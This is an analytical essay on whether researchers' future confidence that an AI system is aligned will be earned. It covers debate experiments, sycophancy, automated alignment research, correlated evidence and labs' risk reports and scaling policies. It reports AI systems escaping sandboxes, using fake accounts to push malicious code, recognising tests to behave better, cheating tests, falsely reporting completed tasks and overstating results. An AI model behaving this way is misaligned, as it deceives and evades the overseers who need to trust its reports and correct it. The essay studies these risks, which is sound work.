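Debate is meant to make a model's mistakes easier to catch. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. These results are much more encouraging than those from experiments with a single persuader, perhaps partly because an opponent can point out what the other side has left out. The debaters could also quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

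But it is harder to show that debate is better than trusting a model that is usually right. Studies often compare debate with a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts that adviser will be right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method did better than judges who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer. In their own smaller experiment, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read an argument for each answer. Those arguments included no rebuttals, so the experiment did not test full debate.

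Trusting a usually accurate model is an especially weak strategy for claim A. From a system's record on law or surgery, the researcher can learn a lot about its knowledge but little about whether it would be honest about itself. Debate could help more if the debaters can point to something she can check, such as a test log. They would have nothing comparable to point to for situations that haven't happened yet.

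### Flattery and reasoning that feeds on itself

A model can also make people overconfident by agreeing with them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across their experiments. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues modelled a chatbot that tends to confirm what its user already thinks, and showed that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner could become very confident in a false claim after talking to it. Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false did not remove the problem, and neither did warning the reasoner that the chatbot might be flattering her.

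A simple example shows how true statements can have this effect. Suppose the researcher leans towards thinking that a system is aligned, and discusses its test results with a chatbot. Each result is favourable with probability 0.6 if the system is aligned and 0.4 if it isn't. At each of ten turns, the chatbot looks at three new results and tells her one, choosing a favourable one whenever it can. If the system is misaligned, she will hear, on average, roughly eight favourable results and two unfavourable ones. After hearing these, someone who starts with a probability of 0.4 that the system is aligned will rise to 0.88 if they think the chatbot picks results at random. Someone who starts at the same probability but knows how the chatbot picks them will fall to 0.19, because if the system were aligned, the chatbot would rarely see three unfavourable results at once and have to report one.

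A general warning that some chatbots flatter people is less useful than this, because she must also work out whether hers does. If her views about chatbots are accurate, the limit on growth still applies on average over all the chatbots she might meet, but it doesn't protect her if the one she has met flatters people.

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested a related prediction in 2026 by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers with help from an AI. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often as those who talked to an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also increased people's confidence about as much as one told to flatter them.

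Language models can reinforce their own opinions in a similar way. Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues measured this in 2025 using a metric they called the Martingale Score. They compared a model's credence in a claim before and after it reasoned about the claim, and checked whether the first credence predicted the direction of the change. The first credence should not predict the direction if the model has the martingale property. If a model that starts at 0.8 tends to rise and one that starts at 0.2 tends to fall, the model's reasoning is reinforcing its initial opinion.

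This bias appeared in most of the models and settings tested, which included forecasting, questions about values and reviews of academic papers. Where the answers could be checked, models with more of the bias tended to be less accurate. So if an AI system initially favours claim A and becomes more confident in it after thinking longer, the researcher shouldn't treat the increase as new evidence. She could ask for the system's first estimate and compare it with the later one on many questions with known answers.

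The score, like the test of belief movement, can miss a general drift towards "aligned", because a model that raised its credence by the same amount whatever its starting credence would score zero.

### From lay people to alignment researchers

Nearly all the people in these experiments were students, freelancers or paid survey participants, and most talked to an AI for a few minutes about politics, conspiracy theories or factual questions. Alignment researchers differ from them in ways that could make persuasion harder or easier.

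Knowledge seems to protect people a little against persuasion by AI. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments did better than false ones only with people who were already very confident in their answers. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, but people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Many researchers at AI laboratories probably belong to both groups.

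Researchers also have weeks instead of minutes, and can run experiments or ask colleagues. These advantages help with questions that an experiment can settle, but less with predictions about how a system will behave when unwatched. Researchers may wait years for feedback on those predictions, while the students received theirs within minutes.

The experiments suggest that 95% is too high for a single conversation about something a person has already thought about. Moving from 0.4 to 0.95 would be a change of 55 points, and most of the average changes were under 20. Suppose instead that two years of persuasion would make the researcher confident only 30% of the time, again whether or not the system is aligned. If the chance that persuasion is the route is 0.2, her credence in A, given that she becomes confident, rises from 0.73 to 0.84. If the chance is 0.5, it rises from 0.55 to 0.70, still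 too low to justify signing the contract that needs 0.75.

A laboratory could replace the guess of 30% with a measurement. Its researchers could spend several weeks with AI systems that argue for false claims about models whose flaws the organisers know. The organisers would count how often the researchers came to believe the false claims, and then tell them the truth.

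## Whether future confidence in alignment will be earned

Persuasion is only one way the researcher could reach 0.95. Alignment research might succeed and give her good reasons to be confident. Or AI systems might do the research without trying to mislead anyone, make mistakes that nobody notices, and leave her just as confident. How much she should trust her later credence depends on how likely each of the three is.

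### What alignment researchers expect

People who work on alignment disagree about how well the next few years will go. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment isn't solved but increasingly looks solvable. Two months earlier, his colleague Evan Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hardest parts, such as overseeing systems smarter than people, still lie ahead. Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, but also finds failure "unfortunately plausible". When the software company AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in 2024, few thought the field was on track to solve alignment before AI matched human abilities.

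These opinions are about whether people will solve the problem, while the researcher's 80% is about what she will believe. A pessimist could accept her forecast, because he might expect familiarity and money to make people inside laboratories confident whether or not they have solved anything. But an optimist who trusts his later judgement can accept it only if his credence today is at least 0.76. So anyone who predicts that sound research will probably make people confident should already be fairly confident.

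Published assessments haven't become steadily more reassuring either. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 rated the risk from misalignment "low", which is slightly worse. This doesn't show that Anthropic thought its newer models were less well aligned, since they were also more capable and could do more harm, but anyone who expected the ratings to improve each year has been wrong so far.

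### Better scores from suspicious models

The best evidence for optimism is that newer models behave better in tests. Anthropic tests whether its models will reach outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

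Mythos 5 had also misbehaved outside a sandbox. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

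But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In October, XenoSpectrum had already described a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested.

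In a simple model, an aligned system reaches outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, through misjudgement. A misaligned system also does so in 3% of scenarios when it suspects a test, but in 40% when it doesn't.

| Share of scenarios in which the misaligned system suspects a test | How often it reaches outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 21.5% |
| 80% | 10.4% |
| 96% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 3% |

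If the misaligned system suspects a test half the time, a few dozen scenarios will usually expose it. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the testers have to distinguish a rate of 4.5% from one of 3%, which takes more than 500 scenarios.

Mythos 5.2 may not fit this model. An AI system can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently, and a well-aligned system would notice clumsy tests too. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 3.1% also come from different tests.

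Testers could recover much of the lost information by looking only at scenarios where the system shows no suspicion. About 40 out of 1,000 scenarios would qualify, and the misaligned system would reach outside the sandbox in about 16 of them, compared with one for the aligned system. But this works only if a system that suspects a test reveals it, for example in its written reasoning.

That condition is becoming harder to rely on. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, drawing on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI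 had anticipated.

If tests become less informative, sound research will change people's credences less. The researcher should then lower her forecast of 80%, unless she expects to keep treating good scores as if they were as informative as before.

### How honest research could mislead

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems does more of the alignment research on the next. People and the current system study its successor, estimate how likely it is to be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), and deploy it if the risk looks low. The successor then helps to assess the system after it.

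Bowkis and colleagues argue that the research may convince everyone that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no system sabotages it. The plan could also fail because a scheming system sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the successor, but they set those possibilities aside.

They argue that the research must produce a safety assessment that gives a low and accurate probability of scheming. The assessment could be one person's judgement or even a survey of a laboratory's staff, and need not be a formal document, so the researcher's own 0.95 may one day count as evidence for the handover. Showing that a system isn't scheming would not establish claim A, because a system can misbehave without a hidden plan.

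They then claim that producing such an assessment involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. One example is working out what an experiment on a small model implies for a much more capable one. A mathematical proof, by contrast, has a clear standard, and people are good at recognising a bus in a picture even without a precise one. Researchers can't safely test the new system by putting it where it could cause serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and models that they have trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how relevant each result is and how the results fit together.

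The next premise is that mistakes in AI research will be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. AI systems can also write so much that reviewers have to hurry. Copies of one system are likely to make the same errors because they share the same training. In time, AI systems may offer arguments that no human can follow.

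Current models already make related mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such tasks in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues note that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this kind of correction, because an assessment that is too optimistic may lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

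AI researchers would therefore have to judge such questions well the first time, and nobody has a reliable way to train them for that. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, learning to predict their results won't help much. Developers could also use methods such as debate to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of these smaller judgements will still be hard, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine them when their errors are related.

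An incomplete check can look complete, as one of Anthropic's investigations shows. In July 2026 the company described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had found them through an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the missing set in August while collecting material to share with METR, an independent AI evaluator. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

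The comparison with human research is the weakest part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues say that research done by AI could contain more errors after human review than human research does, but they give no error rates for either. Human researchers also share assumptions and write to please reviewers.

The premise about correction is strongest for the most dangerous systems. It is weaker for Mythos 5, because incidents exposed its faults before they caused a catastrophe and developers could learn from them. The system in claim A may fall between these two cases. It might be too weak to cause a catastrophe itself, but mistakes in its research could affect how people assess every later system.

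### Ten papers and one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if the uncertainty reported in each paper behind it is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system writing ten papers, each giving evidence that the system's successor isn't scheming. If the papers share an unnoticed assumption, together they support the conclusion much less than they seem to. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers for this case, but the running example can supply some.

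Suppose each paper gives a favourable result if the system is aligned. If the system is misaligned, the paper gives a favourable result only when one of its assumptions is false, which has a probability of one half. A favourable result is then twice as likely if the system is aligned, so it doubles the odds on claim A.

The researcher's credence of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated assumptions, a misaligned system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten favourable results, so seeing ten raises her odds to 2,048 to 3, a credence of 0.9985. If all ten papers rely on the same assumption, a misaligned system will produce ten favourable results half the time, so seeing them only doubles her odds to 4 to 3, a credence of 0.57.

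| Separate assumptions behind the ten papers | Credence in A after ten favourable results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.9985 |

She usually won't know how many separate assumptions the papers rest on. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the papers are unrelated and a 10% chance that they all share one assumption, her credence should be 0.93. That is still high, but the chance that she is wrong is almost 50 times what it would be if she were sure that the papers were unrelated. Her credence should still be 0.93 even with a hundred papers of the same kind, if the chance that they all share one assumption stays at 10%.

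Hidden correlation could explain her original forecast. Suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption, and that if the system is misaligned, there is a two-in-three chance that the assumption is false and all ten results come out favourable anyway. Each favourable result, on its own, multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she treats the ten results as independent, her credence rises to 0.97. The chance that this happens is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 80%, and if it does, her credence in A should be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Both figures match the running example, though nobody has lied to her, hidden a result or tried to persuade her. She can suspect today that this will happen without knowing which assumption will turn out to be false.

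Checking papers in pairs won't always reveal that their errors are related. Suppose we flip two fair coins. One paper is wrong if the first coin lands heads, another if the second lands heads, and a third if the coins match. Learning that one paper is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is. But if both coins land heads, all three papers are wrong. This happens a quarter of the time, twice as often as if their errors were fully independent.

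Failures can also become correlated suddenly. Many papers may assume that a system can't do gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training to protect its goals. If a new system learns to do this, all those papers fail together.

Anthropic's August report has to combine evidence in this way. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. The four supporting arguments are based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they can fail separately. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, both the tests of current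 models and the experience with earlier ones would be weaker evidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

A laboratory could ask an AI system to pick out the few most important papers, to reduce what people had to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the laboratory would then have to trust the system's choice. They suggest instead having AI systems design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate AI system would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and people would have far fewer results to check. This would make shared assumptions easier to look for, but the new studies could still inherit them.

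### The case for relying on AI researchers

Refusing to use AI systems for alignment research also has risks. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while people do all the alignment research, alignment will probably fall behind.

Carlsmith defends a version of Leike's 2022 plan, which first aims to build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. Anyone able to align a superintelligence directly should also be able to align these weaker systems, and could then use their help. So the plan should work whenever direct alignment would, and it may work in other cases too. This is a good reason to try the plan, but it doesn't mean a laboratory will know whether these systems are aligned.

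To find out whether confidence in alignment is earned, Carlsmith suggests examining both the research and the process that produced it. People often trust a colleague's work partly because they have evidence that she is trying to do it well. That evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so its work needs closer checking. But laboratories can test AI systems that do research in ways that they can't test people. They can give a system the same problem a thousand times, or plant errors in a paper and count how many it finds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving systems the records of finished research projects they haven't seen, and comparing the systems' conclusions with the known results.

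Carlsmith would start by automating experimental alignment research, which people can evaluate more easily, and use large amounts of it to improve methods for evaluating other alignment research. He also expects help from other industries, because companies that want AI to do science will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, though perhaps too late to help alignment research.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers leaving virtually all the work to AI systems, including strategic decisions. The first systems need not be perfect if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, a situation he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at over 90%, even with only about a month to spare. He would hand over to systems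 only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme. He thinks a rushed handover would be very dangerous.

Greenblatt's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues depends partly on whether mistakes accumulate. If each generation has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance of getting through ten generations safely is 60%. If that risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance is 90%. But this improvement would require systems that recognise errors their predecessors missed, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt anyone knows how to train them.

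The 90% also depends on a good start. Greenblatt assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and with systems that behave differently when they know they are being tested. These problems are two of the main reasons to doubt claim A. If the researcher assigns a good start the same probability as claim A, 0.4, the chance of success by this method is about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

### What automated researchers have achieved

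AI systems already do alignment research well when people can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce in smaller models, including deception and flattery. For each problem, five copies of Opus worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They surveyed the literature, proposed methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed, and it failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

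For all ten problems, the leading method also improved performance on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

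Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. If the scores had a random error of about three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look roughly eight points better than it was. Results on the unseen test are stronger evidence that the methods worked, because that test played no part in choosing the leading ones. But when the AI researchers optimised for only one test, their gains did not generalise.

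The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe also requires AI systems to align more capable successors, and Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive, but the audit covered only problems that people already knew to look for.

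The study also found that many of the AI's methods were similar. For flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. This probably did little harm here, because the methods were judged by measured results. But similarity of this kind makes evidence correlated, so if many copies of an AI system agreed about claim A, their agreement might be little more evidence than the opinion of one copy.

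Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. Usually, an AI doing the research had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, the AI tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the results in other ways.

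AI has done worse on more open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. METR (2026) reported in a summary of its tests of Mythos 5 that the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on.

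These abilities are improving quickly, so the shortfall may not last. A more worrying problem for the researcher is that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could catch this because it could measure how well the methods worked. If an AI system overstates how well its experiments predict a future system's unwatched behaviour, she will have no such measurement to check its claims against.

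### Why outside reviewers thought the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an outside evaluator. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

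The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR had more access when it studied the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It had been more critical of the February 2026 report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

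Other people can't fully check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reader who adopts METR's conclusion is therefore trusting METR's interpretation of evidence she can't see.

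Even if METR is right that the risk is low, that gives the researcher little reason to raise her credence in claim A. Suppose she gives a current model a 0.6 chance of being misaligned, and gives such a model, if misaligned, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 0.6%. If greater capabilities raise the 1% to 30% in two years, the risk becomes 18%, even though she is no less confident that the model is aligned. A laboratory could correctly rate the risk as low for years without learning whether its models are aligned. After years of reading that the risk is low, she may feel reassured about a new system whose capabilities are no longer limited enough to keep it low.

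## What to decide now

Suppose the researcher's manager also expects the whole laboratory to be 95% confident in claim A in two years. It would be a mistake to move the alignment team to other work today on the grounds that everyone will soon agree the system is aligned, even if that later confidence deserved complete trust.

### A forecast that depends on the work

The researcher's 0.4 is based on the assumption that the alignment team will carry out its plans. Suppose she would give claim A only 0.15 if the team stopped. The manager's forecast is based on the same assumption, so it can't be a reason to cancel the work.

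Stopping the work would eliminate nearly all of the laboratory's expected gain from the handover contract, which scores +10 if the system is aligned and −30 if it isn't. Suppose again that sound testing makes her confident in 90% of aligned systems and 5% of misaligned ones, and that she signs whenever she is confident. With the work, the contract is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 30 = 2.7. Without it, the contract is worth 0.15 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.85 × 0.05 × 30, or less than 0.1, and the same favourable tests would justify a credence in alignment of only 0.76 instead of 0.92.

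The decision depends on how much the work raises the probability of A, which her confidence alone doesn't determine. If that probability is 0.95 with the work and 0.94 without it, the team can probably move, but if it is 0.95 with the work and 0.30 without it, the team should stay. The same reasoning applies to someone who expects to despair of A, because raising its probability from 0.15 to 0.4 is worth a lot even though failure remains more likely.

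The record of other laboratories could mislead the manager. If laboratories usually disband their alignment teams after solving the problem, systems will be aligned more often at laboratories without a team, but disbanding the team won't have caused this.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about AI risk in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the people who build AI can change the chance of disaster, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

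### Endorsing beliefs by their route

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes, as a general rule, endorsing only those later beliefs that come from legitimate reasoning. Demski calls reasoning legitimate only if it really deserves endorsement, and people can be wrong about which reasoning does.

Demski describes an AI that fully endorses its future opinions and so would act today on any correction it expected to receive later. But it would trust those corrections even if it had taken over the feedback system and was correcting itself. Demski therefore wants the AI to estimate how legitimate each possible future is as a source of feedback, so that it would give no weight to approval won by manipulating its trainers.

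The researcher can do the same by making her present credence depend on how she reaches her later credence as well as on its value. With the figures used earlier, her present credence should be 0.92 if she will become confident through sound testing and 0.40 if she will become confident through persuasion. If there is a 0.2 chance that the route is persuasion and she signs whenever she is confident, she loses about 0.5 on average. If she can tell the routes apart and signs only after sound testing, she gains about 2.2.

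If an AI predicts which conclusions people would endorse and searches for the one they would endorse most, Demski expects the search to find and exploit a flaw in their judgement. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 safety arguments, and reviewers would rate ten misleading ones highest and 990 sound ones next. Picking the top-rated argument always produces a misleading one, while picking at random from the 1,000 highest-rated does so only 1% of the time. Demski suggests random selection of this kind, called quantilizing, as a minimum precaution. It helps only if misleading arguments are rare among the highly rated ones, which critics of automated alignment research doubt.

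Demski doesn't expect a simple theory of legitimacy and instead lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy. From this list, the researcher could check whether people who might object had the chance to, whether someone could make an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion, and whether the method has worked on questions with known answers.

One reader of the essay objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, sometimes within the same person, and that following different ideas could lead to different final views. This could undermine Demski's hope that a roughly legitimate process would correct its mistakes and become more legitimate, because two such processes might move towards different standards. Demski also concedes that ruling out most ways of manipulating people but missing a few could be catastrophic.

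The objection is serious for an AI that will guide its own learning indefinitely. It matters less for a single contract, because people who disagree about legitimacy in general can still agree that a test counts if a misaligned system would have failed it. They are more likely to disagree about an argument that an AI system wrote and people checked. The laboratory could choose to sign only if the evidence also satisfies the stricter colleagues, but this would delay a good handover if they are too strict.

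### Robert Fogel's job offer

It is harder to sort your beliefs by how you came to hold them once the influences behind them have changed you, so some people try to avoid those influences. When Robert Fogel, later a Nobel laureate in economics, graduated from college, his father offered him a well-paid job in the family's meat-packing business, and a left-wing youth organisation offered him work as an activist. His father argued that if he really believed in the cause, he could take the higher salary and pay several other people to work for it. Fogel saw the sense in this, but he expected that if he joined the business he would give away less each year until he gave nothing, so he became an activist in 1948.

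The economist Robin Hanson asks in a blog post, *Future Self Paternalism*, why Fogel should have distrusted a later self who would be just as intelligent and rational, and better informed.

Fogel had a good answer about the salary. Getting used to a high income would probably have weakened his commitment whether or not the cause was a good one, so the change would not have been evidence about the cause. His objection was therefore prudent, because it was to the influence and not only to the conclusion. But spending every day among activists would also have affected his views whether or not they were right, and he seems not to have worried about that. To that extent he was protecting a conclusion. Still, he hadn't shut himself off from argument. He stopped working as an activist in 1956 and came to reject communism as unscientific.

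Hanson's other example is the philosopher Toby Ord, who wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least 10% of his income to charity. Ord replied that he was mainly guarding against a change in what he wanted, since his later self might know more but be less willing to give. He also saw some risk that his beliefs would become biased, because people are inclined to accept moral claims that suit them.

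The reflection principle doesn't cover changes in what people want. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Fernando, who can irrevocably sign over 10% of his future pension to charity but knows that once retired he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew proposes that people decide by a weighted average of their values at different times. Suppose Fernando now scores the donation at 10 and the inheritance at 6, and will later score them at 4 and 9. He should then sign only if his present values get more than five-ninths of the weight.

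The researcher's values may also change. At a credence of 0.6, signing the contract is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 to her today. If two years of owning shares lead her to count a misaligned handover as −10 instead of −30, signing will be worth +2, and she will sign even though she is no more confident than before. She should therefore write down the values she assigns to the outcomes as well as her credence.

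### When a rule beats later judgement

Suppose the researcher can commit the laboratory now to signing only if she is confident and outside reviewers confirm the result. The reviewers would confirm 60% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, regardless of what had convinced her. The table compares this rule with leaving the decision to her later self. Never signing is worth 0.

| Chance that persuasion is the route | Value if her later self decides | Value under the rule |
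|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | −5.3 | 1.3 |

If her later judgement is certain to be sound, the rule costs her almost a quarter of the contract's value, because it blocks four in ten good handovers. But the rule is the better choice once the chance of persuasion passes about 4%, because a wrongly signed contract loses three times as much as a good one gains.

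The rule is harder to justify when the stakes are lower. For the pilot project that scores +11 or −9, the rule does better only if the chance of persuasion is above about 31%. A laboratory should therefore save binding rules for decisions it can't easily reverse, and leave small experiments to the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

A rule also needs to allow for surprises. Ord's pledge left him free to break it for a very good reason, such as needing a year's salary to save his life, but if he broke it for a poor one, he would feel bad and other people would think less of him. A laboratory could allow exceptions if it publishes its reasons and people with no stake in the handover agree. If the researcher could grant exceptions herself, anyone able to talk her into the contract could probably also talk her into an exception.

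### How Anthropic changed its rules

AI developers have tried to bind themselves in this way. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable enough to need them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time.

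The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards.

But the company also kept changing the rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the post on the rewrite give these changes and reasons, among others:

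| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for each safety level by the time it develops models at the level below | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level mostly don't depend on such theft |
| February 2026 | Promises to delay now depend on what competitors do | Unclear thresholds, an anti-regulatory climate, and safeguards too hard to achieve alone |
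| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None stated |
| July 2026 | Steady progress does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools | Steady progress may simply continue without accelerating |

One way to distinguish changes due to learning from changes due to pressure is to ask whether Anthropic would have had the same reason for a change if the old rule had been easy to follow and the company had no competitors. The March 2025 change clearly passes this test. The argument for the May 2025 change might also be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it had to start meeting it, when pressure would be strongest.

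The February 2026 rewrite mixes the two. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. These problems are a good reason to replace the thresholds, but not to weaken the promise to pause. When Anthropic had been unsure before, it added the safeguards as a precaution.

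The other reasons are about pressure. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Pressure can still be a legitimate reason if it changes what a promise would achieve. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe, though it says this has not yet happened.

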